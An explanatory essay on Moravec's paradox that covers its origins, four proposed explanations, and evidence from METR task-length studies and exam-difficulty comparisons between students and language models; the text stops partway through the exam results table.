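# Moravec's paradox: why machines master exams before toddlers' skills, and what that does to age and grade labels

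## What Moravec's paradox claims and how it could be tested

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines reach adult performance at reasoning and on tests before they match a small child's perception, movement and everyday physical sense. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility".

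Children learn to walk and pick up toys years before they can play a passable game of checkers, the reverse of the order Moravec's paradox describes for machines. Adults usually assume the later skill is harder. Describing software as "high-school level" relies on this human order. If machines acquire skills in a different order, it is unclear what such a label means.

### The programs behind the claim

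Moravec was generalising from about thirty years of artificial intelligence (AI) research. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) judged that Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John Shaw, found proofs about as well as a novice human logician. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, from 1964, solved algebra problems worded in simple English. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reports that by 1965 computers could also prove geometry theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers.

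Planning programs followed, including STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1971. It worked out how to get from one arrangement of objects to another, and stacking blocks became the textbook example. The programmer describes the world as a list of statements, such as that block A is on the table and that nothing is on block B. Each action comes with the statements that must be true beforehand and those it makes true or false. Putting A on B requires that the hand is holding A and that B is clear; afterwards A is on B and B is no longer clear. The program searches for a series of actions that leads from the starting list to the desired one. It never has to find a block, judge its distance or close a gripper on it, because the programmer has already described the scene in the list.

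In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that reasoning programs could gather their own information. Moravec called the result a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. A six-month-old child would have done much better. The gap remained in 1991. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that could hold their own among the world's hundred best chess players if the moves were typed in, but robotics could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces.

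Marvin Minsky of MIT came to the same view, also by working with toy blocks. In the late 1960s he and a colleague, Seymour Papert, set out to combine a mechanical hand, a camera and a computer into a robot that could build with children's blocks. Minsky describes the work in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. The robot took several years and hundreds of small programs, some of which used touch sensors in the fingers to check that a block was where the camera had located it. The builders even had to think through the rule against taking a block out of the tower to use it again, which any adult would call common sense. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

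Minsky compares the dates in *Uncommon Sense*, another section of the book. One program solved hard problems in mathematical logic in 1956 and another solved college-level calculus problems in 1961, but robots that could see and move well enough to build simple towers arrived only in the 1970s. Neither of the "expert" programs contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them similar, whereas a child building a house of blocks needs to know about shape, colour, support and balance, and to keep track of what comes next.

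The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the point in *The Language Instinct* (1994) as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, partly attributed the paradox to who had defined the field. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he wrote that early researchers had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and symbolic integration. They had not counted what a four-year-old does without effort, like telling a coffee cup from a chair or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room.

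These statements are not independent evidence, because Moravec and Minsky argue from much the same handful of programs and block-stacking robots. None of the four drew a sample of tasks. Moravec attributed the gap to evolution, which has had far longer to perfect seeing and moving than reasoning, but he did not think the gap was permanent. In 1991 he forecast mass-produced robots with roughly the brain power of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason between 2030 and 2040.

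### What Newell called a myth

Summaries of the paradox sometimes add that Allen Newell, one of the makers of Logic Theorist, had called the idea a "myth". Newell was discussing an older dispute, five years before *Mind Children* came out, and so was not replying to Moravec. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983) lists some thirty disputes that had divided researchers, including one over problem-solving and recognition that Newell dated to 1955–1965. Engineers who described minds with continuous quantities worked on recognising letters, speech and pictures. AI researchers, who wrote programs that manipulate symbols, worked on games, theorems and puzzles, and thought recognition rather trivial by comparison.

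According to Newell, that attitude gave rise to the "myth" that machines could take over people's higher reasoning without much trouble, while the abilities people share with other animals and use without thinking, such as recognition, would be very hard to mechanise. People who believed this could regard recognition as the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving as an add-on.

Newell called the general claim a myth, in very nearly the form that Moravec would later give it. But he offered no argument against it and moved on to how the two research communities drifted apart. He also warned readers that he was a partisan in parts of this history. Elsewhere in the chapter he granted much of the pattern, noting that early programs could prove theorems, play chess, do symbolic integration and balance assembly lines, yet could not do the "presumably trivial tasks" that make up common sense.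 His use of the word "myth" is therefore weak evidence against the paradox.

Another entry in Newell's list is more useful for testing the idea. In 1965 a program by Lawrence Roberts recognised three-dimensional solids by dividing a scene into parts and drawing inferences from a model of what the scene could contain. This kind of recognition is largely reasoning, so sorting tasks into "reasoning" and "perception" by their names is a poor way to begin. It is safer to ask how hard each task is.

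### A rough human timetable

Developmental psychologists usually report an age of acquisition, the age by which most children can do a task. The ages below are approximate and apply to typically developing children.

| Skill | Rough age | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 4 to 5 months | Reaching for a toy and holding it |
| Tracking hidden objects | 8 to 9 months | Searching for a toy after watching someone cover it |
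| Walking | About 12 months | Taking several steps without support |
| Counting | 3½ to 4 years | Knowing that the last number word gives the size of the set |
| False-belief tasks | 4 to 5 years | Predicting what a person will do who believes something untrue |
| Long division | 10 to 12 years | Carrying out the written procedure |
| Algebra | 12 to 15 years | Solving equations for an unknown |

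Some of these ages depend heavily on the test. In the 1980s Renée Baillargeon and colleagues found that infants of four or five months look longer at events in which a hidden object seems to have stopped existing, months before they will search for a hidden object themselves. The ages for long division and algebra depend on schools. A new curriculum can move them by a year, and adults who never went to school may have neither skill, whereas children learn to walk without lessons. The table therefore runs from skills that almost everyone acquires untaught to skills that people acquire only through teaching. Because the skills learned later also depend more on formal teaching, we can't tell from the ages alone whether age or teaching matters to a machine.

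### Hard for people, hard for machines

A task can be hard for people in the sense that they learn it late, that few adults can do it at all, or that those who can do it need a long time. It can be hard for machines in the sense that they first succeeded at it late, that their accuracy is low, or that it needs a lot of data and computation. Moravec tended to measure difficulty by computing power. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Minsky asked why experts' work is easier to *program* than children's play, so his measure was the programmer's labour.

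Both were writing mostly about machines in which people had to build each skill by hand. Many current systems learn from data instead. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained to predict text, then usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. This is repeated over billions or trillions of fragments. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so a user can ask it about a photograph or a diagram.

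For such systems, "hard" often means hard to learn from the available data, whereas it used to mean hard to write down as rules. The checkers program and the block-stacking robot were separate machines, and neither could do the other's job. A single vision-language model can take both a mathematics exam and a picture test made for toddlers, so the two abilities can now be compared within one system.

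Mental arithmetic shows how much the measures of difficulty can differ. By age of acquisition, multiplying 47 by 68 in the head falls in the middle of childhood, since pupils learn to multiply such numbers at about nine or ten, long after walking and some years before algebra. Most adults can do it with a pencil, but far fewer can without one. By working time it is slow, and longer calculations are much slower. William Shanks spent several years computing pi by hand to 707 digits, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. Moravec thought that paperwork tires people mainly because they have to shut out everything else in their minds, and only a little because of the procedure itself.

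Machines mastered arithmetic first. Moravec pointed out that a few cogwheels in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator add better and faster than a human mind. Yet GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, got only about 29% of two-digit multiplications right in OpenAI's own tests, although it got every two-digit addition right. Later models do far better, either by writing out the intermediate steps or by running a program. Arithmetic therefore ranks as easy if researchers measure how early machines could do it or how little machinery it needs, but as hard if they measure GPT-3's accuracy at multiplication. Researchers who rank tasks by their difficulty for machines have to specify the machine and the measure.

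### A strong and a weak version

In the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, described a test that would measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then plot one against the other. Narayanan wrote that the paradox had never been tested empirically, and argued that it seems to hold only because researchers leave out tasks that don't interest them. Narayanan was criticizing a sweeping version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and the reverse. Moravec claimed much less in the sentence about checkers and one-year-olds.

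Moravec's paradox can be read as a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that, across tasks in general, the harder a task is for humans, the easier it tends to be for machines, which is also the literal meaning of Pinker's slogan. The weak claim is that machines are worse at some skills humans learn early than at some they learn late, so the order in which humans learn skills does not fit machines.

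A small calculation makes the difference plain. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, looks at every pair of items and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. The seven skills in the timetable form 21 pairs. Suppose that machines acquired them in the human order, except that grasping and then walking came last. Grasping would be out of order with five other skills and walking with four, so D is 9, C is 12 and τ is about 0.14. In this invented case the weak version is true, with nine inverted pairs to show for it, and the strong version is false on the same list, because the overall relation is still slightly positive.

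Different evidence would therefore refute each version. A correlation of zero or above would refute the strong version, provided the tasks were chosen by a rule that ignores how striking they are. Single examples count for little in testing it. One solid example of an early skill trailing a late one is enough to establish the weak version, and refuting it would require showing that no such example exists. That makes the weak version easy to defend, perhaps too easy, unless its defenders name the skills and the measure beforehand.

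The result of any test also depends on how broadly a skill is defined. Robots were already spray-painting and spot-welding cars when Moravec wrote in 1991, so in one sense machines could move well. But those robots worked in factories, where the same part arrives in the same place every time, while a one-year-old grasps unfamiliar things on an untidy floor. Anyone who compares a chess computer with a toddler's hand has to decide whether the fair comparison for chess on a keyboard is grasping in an ordinary room or only grasping on an assembly line.

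The weak version also needs a date. If a robot matched a one-year-old in every respect next year, machines would no longer lag at early skills, but they would still have mastered chess first.

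## Theoretical arguments for why early human skills come late to machines

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why machines could play checkers decades before they could reliably pick up the pieces. They point to evolution, computing power, training data, and the gap between skills people can write down as rules and skills they can't. Any of the four would account for the examples Moravec and Minsky gave, but they lead to different predictions about other skills, such as conversation or walking on rough ground, so later events can help distinguish them. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Jacob Schaal (2025) had language models score 19,000 work tasks against several of these explanations.

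### Evolution

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Human ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these skills. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older knowledge that people use without noticing. He added in 1991 that people had underrated their skill at seeing and moving because everybody has it, as do most animals, and had overrated their skill at reasoning because nothing rivalled them at it until computers came along.

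On this argument, machines should match older human skills later, because evolution has had longer to improve those skills. If natural selection has been improving human vision for hundreds of millions of years, an engineer needs a very good design to equal it, whereas a fairly simple program can match people at chess if they are rather bad at it in absolute terms.

A skill's evolutionary age does not always predict how hard it is for machines. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, notes that basic communication is old, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can talk. Erdil therefore adds the condition that the skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Communicating well brings little advantage in a species whose other members communicate badly, so selection on it was weak until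 human culture took off.

Erdil also argues that the paradox surprises people because they judge a task by how far the best performers outdo the rest. Strong natural selection makes people alike, so the skills it has shaped most feel easy. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. This gap between the median person and the best can be measured, and the wider it is among people with equal training, the sooner machines should take over the task. In December 2024 Erdil expected machines to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, and automation in software and mathematics has since gone much as the essay forecast.

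Extra time for selection only matters if there was still room for improvement. If evolution found a near-perfect way of grasping early on, the next hundred million years added nothing. Erdil concedes this, but answers that AI's poor performance at such tasks suggests there was a lot to improve. That poor performance is what the theory is meant to explain, so it can't also serve as evidence that there was room for improvement.

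The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, asked what evolution actually hands down to a newborn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hunt from the start. Deer mice that grow up with foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. Learning can't explain this, because the animals have had almost no time to learn. Yet the genome is far too small to hold a plan of the finished brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ cells takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need

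10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome holds at most about a gigabyte, which is several hundred thousand times too small to specify every connection in the human brain. Zador concludes that it instead carries rules for wiring a brain that let animals learn certain things very quickly. On this view, evolution and childhood are two rounds of learning, one inside the other, and an artificial neural network has to learn what both provide.

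The age at which a child acquires a skill measures only the last part of the skill's development. A baby who grasps a toy at five months has needed those months in addition to whatever natural selection had already contributed.

Zador and colleagues later tested part of the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They trained a network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers to read handwritten digits, then trained a second network, with only about 2,000, to regenerate the first one's connections. The regenerated network read 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for the ordinary network, so a very short recipe can carry a working skill. The experiment gave less support to the idea that the recipe speeds up later learning. The inherited wiring made the network slightly slower at learning to sort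 pictures of clothing, although in a deeper network trained on colour photographs, passing on just the first layers did help with a new task.

Zador predicted from this argument that if engineers could build a machine with the abilities of a mouse, language and reasoning might follow quite easily, because evolution added them so recently. Within a few years, language models were writing fluent prose and solving mathematics problems before anyone had built a machine that could match a mouse.

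### Narayanan's objection

Moravec conceded that reasoning works only because older knowledge supports it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan uses this concession to challenge Moravec's explanation. If human reasoning builds on everything that animal brains learned earlier, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn on its own. The programs Moravec admired, such as STRIPS, reasoned well only in closed settings with complete rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines, so the kind of reasoning most people care about would be hard too.

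This is right about the programs of the 1970s. The best reply is that language models have done what Narayanan doubts is possible. They have no hands, and the early ones had no vision, yet they can work through a loosely worded question about a contract or a bug in a program. Reasoning may well depend on seeing and moving in people but not in machines, because a machine can get its common sense from somewhere else. Language models get much of their common sense about cups, doors and other people from text written by people with bodies.

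The reply weakens Moravec's view that reasoning is not difficult in itself but "just seems so" to us. Language models needed vastly more computing and more examples than a checkers program did, which suggests that reasoning is not a simple skill. They may show that reasoning can develop without a body, but only in a machine trained on an enormous written record of other people's reasoning. The supply of data therefore matters at least as much as the skill's evolutionary age.

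### Computing power

Moravec put numbers on the difficulty of seeing and moving by estimating how much computing they take. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten images a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. To match the retina, a computer must therefore manage

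1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for everything a person does.

By Moravec's account, AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on machines that managed about a million instructions a second, a thousandth of what is needed to match one retina. That was plenty for arithmetic. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computing power slowly floods. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he expected the water to cover the peaks within fifty years.

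The history of robot vision fits the argument that perception requires a lot of computing power. A computer running a million instructions a second could track a white line, and one running a hundred million could follow a road. Finding solid objects in a cluttered bin took about ten billion, or an hour on a slower machine. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, and Narayanan, who criticizes the paradox, attributes the timing to graphics chips. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s but lacked the computing power to use them.

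The estimate for the whole brain is much less secure. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes three successive estimates. In the early 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of nerve cells and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because brain cells tend to be larger than retinal ones, and that change alone raised the estimate to 10¹⁴.

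Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching that speed would take about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

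More recent estimates start from the connections between nerve cells. Erdil multiplies 10¹⁴ connections by 1 to 100 signals a second and gets 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Moravec's figure is at the bottom of this range, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 1999 figure, which Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites, is at the top. Erdil notes that a single H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, has similar raw power. Enough computing may be necessary for dexterity, but it clearly isn't sufficient, since no robot linked to an H100 had human dexterity when the chip came out.

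The available direct comparison of language with robot control is poor. Marc Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, an economic theory paper, estimates that language models need 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations and robot handling or navigation 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ a second, a gap of a hundredfold to ten-millionfold. The language figure is based on posts in an online forum. Bara credits the robot figure to Erdil's essay, which contains no such number. The robot figure also includes physics simulation, which engineers use mostly to train robots, and its upper end is a hundred times Erdil's highest estimate for an entire human brain.

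Nobody has shown that controlling a hand takes more computing than holding a conversation. If anything, the sizes of actual models suggest that it takes less. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, while OpenVLA, a 2024 model that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm, has about seven billion.

### Data

Systems that learn from examples can only learn what the examples contain. People have written an enormous amount of text, mathematics and computer code, but almost nobody has recorded what their fingers feel when they button a shirt. Machines should therefore learn skills that leave a written record sooner than skills that don't.

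Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, offered a calculation in a set of lecture slides. A language model of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, at two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The child's two optic nerves have two million fibres between them, and LeCun credits each with ten bytes a second:

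16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

On these figures, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model. LeCun has since revised both estimates. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second, a twentieth of his earlier figure, and that the training text amounts to 10¹⁴ bytes, five times his earlier figure.

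| | 2024 slides | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| Text for a language model | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Visual input per second | 20 megabytes | 1 megabyte |
| Child's visual input by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's input divided by the model's | about 57 | about 0.6 |

LeCun had earlier said that a four-year-old has taken in fifty times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. By 2026, in a talk reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he described the two amounts as about equal. His conclusion had not changed, so his argument can't have depended much on the byte count. Children born blind also learn to talk and walk, though often later, without any of this visual data.

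Video is not scarce either. LeCun's slides equate the child's 16,000 hours with thirty minutes of uploads to YouTube. His more important argument is that video is hard for machines to learn from, and he explains why in a published conversation in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A model that predicts the next word chooses from a finite vocabulary and can give every candidate a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will come into view, and a model that has to predict every pixel produces a blur. LeCun had worked on predicting video for at least ten years and was surprised that a method as simple as next-word prediction worked so well for text. He now favours systems that predict a simplified description of the scene and ignore the details.

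Robots are short of training data because they need video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Ken Goldberg (2025) writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view what a large vision-language model has learned from, while the largest set of robot data he knew of held about one year. People collect robot data by repeatedly steering a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel.

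Goldberg considers the possible shortcuts. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but badly for handling objects. Grip depends on friction, tiny deformations and exact points of contact, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from flat images. Goldberg prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs and collect data as they work. He has a commercial interest in this approach, because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines have collected 22 years of data. Presumably he leaves those 22 years out of the comparison because they record a single job.

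Walking is much easier for robots than handling objects. The evolutionary argument doesn't clearly explain this difference, because both skills are ancient. The data argument does, because engineers can generate good practice data for legs but not yet for hands.

Goldberg's ratio of 100,000 to one deserves less weight, because it compares years of reading with years of robot operation. Measured in bytes, the robot could have more data. If its cameras recorded at the rate LeCun's 2024 slides give for a child's eyes, one year would produce about 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes, some thirty times the slides' figure for text. But the important quantity is how much a learner can extract from an hour of each, which neither years nor bytes measure. Goldberg and LeCun are right that useful data for handling objects is scarce, but neither calculation shows how scarce.

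The data explanation also doesn't account for much of the history, since Logic Theorist and the early calculus programs didn't learn from data. Nor can a colt's own experience explain why it walks on its first day. The data would have to include the experience of its ancestors, which is Zador's argument.

### Rules and feedback

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to describe how, and can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the difficulty this creates for automation "Polanyi's paradox". A programmer needs a complete procedure to automate a task, and nobody can supply one for tacit skills like these.

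Skills that people learn late might be easier for machines because their rules are already written out, regardless of when the skills evolved. Schools teach long division as a series of written steps that a programmer can copy, whereas no parent teaches a toddler to balance that way.

The argument that machines lack tacit skills because people can't state the rules behind them worked well until machines began to learn from examples instead of following written rules. Nobody has ever written adequate rules for telling a cat from a dog, but systems that learn from labelled photographs can do it. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne still expected automation to depend on whether programmers could plan for every contingency. Epoch AI notes that learning from data later overturned this forecast. Language models can also write fluent English, a tacit skill whose grammatical rules native speakers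 follow but can't state.

In a newer form of the argument, a skill is easy for machines when its answers can be checked, rather than when its rules can be stated. LeCun and Manyika describe a training method in which a language model produces many answers to the same question, something rates them, and the model is adjusted to make the better answers more likely. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof by itself, so the model can practise these tasks without human raters. For most other questions a person has to do the rating, which is slow and expensive. Narayanan makes a similar point about law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but no machine can write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which were sound.

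On this account, machines should be strong at chess, programming and formal mathematics, and weaker where feedback is delayed or has to come from a person. Dexterity falls in between. A robot can usually tell that it has dropped a glass, but each attempt takes real time, and someone has to clean up and replace the glass. Only practice in a simulator avoids these problems, and it brings back Goldberg's difficulty with friction and contact.

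A task can be easy to check and still be hard to do, however. For NP-complete problems, which include many in scheduling and routing, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Newell and Simon ran into this in the 1950s with their General Problem Solver, which treated every problem as a search for something that passes a test. For most interesting problems, the number of candidates grew far too fast. Machines can also learn some tasks without such a checker. Language models, for example, learned to write fluent prose mainly by predicting text.

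### What each explanation predicts

Dexterity is the least useful skill for choosing between the explanations, because the arguments from evolution, data and feedback all imply that it comes late. Language is the most useful, because the predictions about it differ. Moravec placed social interaction among the hardest skills for machines, alongside hand-eye coordination. Zador expected machines to match the abilities of a mouse before they mastered language. Erdil expected language well before dexterity, as the data argument also implies. In the table, "held" means that events so far agree with the prediction.

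| Explanation | Object recognition | Language | Mathematics | Dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Late, like other ancient skills. **Failed**: it came years before fluent language | Before skilled movement (Erdil): held. After mouse-level skills (Zador): **failed** | Early, because it is recent: held | Late: held |
| Computing power | Once computers were thousands of times faster than in 1990: held | Late, at about the same time as skilled hands: **failed** | Early, on modest machines: held for the theorem-provers and calculus programs | Once about 10¹⁴ operations a second were affordable: **failed** |
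| Data | Once large sets of labelled photographs existed: held | Early, because text is abundant: held | Only with many worked examples: **failed** for the programs of 1956 to 1961, which used none | Late, because records of touch and force are scarce: held |
| Rules and feedback | Late or never, because nobody can state the rules: **failed** | Late or never, for the same reason: **failed** | Early, because the rules are explicit and computers can check proofs: held | Late, because practice is slow: held |

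## Do tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines?

The strong version of Moravec's paradox implies that the harder a task is for people, the easier it tends to be for machines. Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that this only seems true because of how AI researchers choose which tasks to talk about.

### The tasks that researchers leave out

A task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Narayanan says researchers discuss only two of these four combinations. Soccer is easy for people and hard for machines, so it is a good test of progress. Web search is hard for people and easy for machines, and companies invest in it because it makes people much more productive.

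The other two combinations get little attention. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, are easy for both people and machines, and programmers solve them routinely. Others, such as predicting stock prices and picking hit songs, are hard for both, and there has been too little progress on them to discuss.

Suppose the world contains 1,000 tasks, split like this:

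| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 400 | 100 |
| **Hard for people** | 100 | 400 |

For two yes-or-no qualities, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where a and d count the tasks that are easy for both and hard for both, and b and c count the mixed ones. Here it comes to

(400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / (500 × 500) = +0.6,

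so tasks that are hard for people are usually hard for machines too. Now suppose researchers talk about every mixed task but only a tenth of the dull ones. That leaves 40 tasks in each dull cell and 100 in each mixed cell, and the correlation becomes

(40 × 40 − 100 × 100) / (140 × 140) ≈ −0.43.

Someone who knew only the tasks that researchers discuss would conclude that the strong version is true. The correlation changes sign once researchers ignore more than three quarters of the dull tasks, because fewer dull tasks than mixed ones then remain.

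This is a selection effect, meaning that the pattern comes from which tasks people picked rather than from the tasks themselves. The numbers are invented, and Narayanan offers no count of real tasks, so the example shows only that selective attention could produce a negative correlation. It also doesn't contradict the weak version, because the 100 tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines still exist, no matter how many uninteresting tasks there are.

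Selection also shapes benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. In January 2026, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that most benchmark makers, including METR, mainly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two (METR, 2026). The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, went further and removed those that the best models could answer, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Google's Humanity's First Exam, whose questions are easy for people, likewise grew out of questions that some model had got wrong. Because such collections start from questions that models failed, they are weak evidence of how human and machine difficulty are related in general.

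### Human working time

Kwa and colleagues, nearly all of them at METR, measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Their 170 tasks come mostly from software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes three seconds, and one of the longest, speeding up a program for testing stock trades, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Leading language models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried each task about eight times.

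The longer a task took people, the less often the models succeeded, which is the opposite of what the strong version predicts. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

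METR has since enlarged the collection to about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar tasks, according to a March 2026 note (METR, 2026). When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new version, most results fell within the uncertainty of the old ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

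Human time predicts averages much better than it predicts single tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If human time were all that mattered, it would have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. The 80% figure is also partly due to the range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours. If every task had taken an hour, human time couldn't have explained any of the differences in success rates.

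Even in software, a task's difficulty for people can be unrelated to its difficulty for models. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of 1,400 freelance programming jobs, and found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and METR's researcher does not know why it didn't predict success.

The relation between task length and model success is also weaker in other kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 41 models to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the answers without edits, and on average 60% passed. The pass rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length.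 When Mertens and colleagues ran the same analysis on METR's data, the slope was four times as steep, so a tenfold increase in length would cut a 60% success rate to about 34%.

In 11 of the 22 job families, the slope of success against task length was not distinguishable from zero. Some of those families had few ratings, such as farming, fishing and forestry with 175, but healthcare practitioners had 5,235 and an almost flat line. The study's design may explain part of the flatness, because each task came with all the information it required, and finding information is much of what makes long jobs difficult. No family showed success rising reliably with length, which the strong version of the paradox would predict.

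### Exam questions and language tests

Exams offer better evidence about human difficulty than working time does, because large numbers of students have already shown which questions are hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models about 4,200 questions from four tests. To estimate how hard each question was for the models, they treated the models as a class of students and used the Rasch model. This formula gives the chance of a correct answer from the difference between a test-taker's ability θ and a question's difficulty b:

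P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

They then compared the models' ranking of the questions with the students'. The table also shows how many questions were trivial for the models (more than 90% of the models answered them correctly) and how many of the students' easiest questions most models got wrong.

| Test | Correlation of student and model difficulty | Trivial for models: all questions | Trivial for models: students' hardest third | Failed by most models: students' easiest third |
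|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

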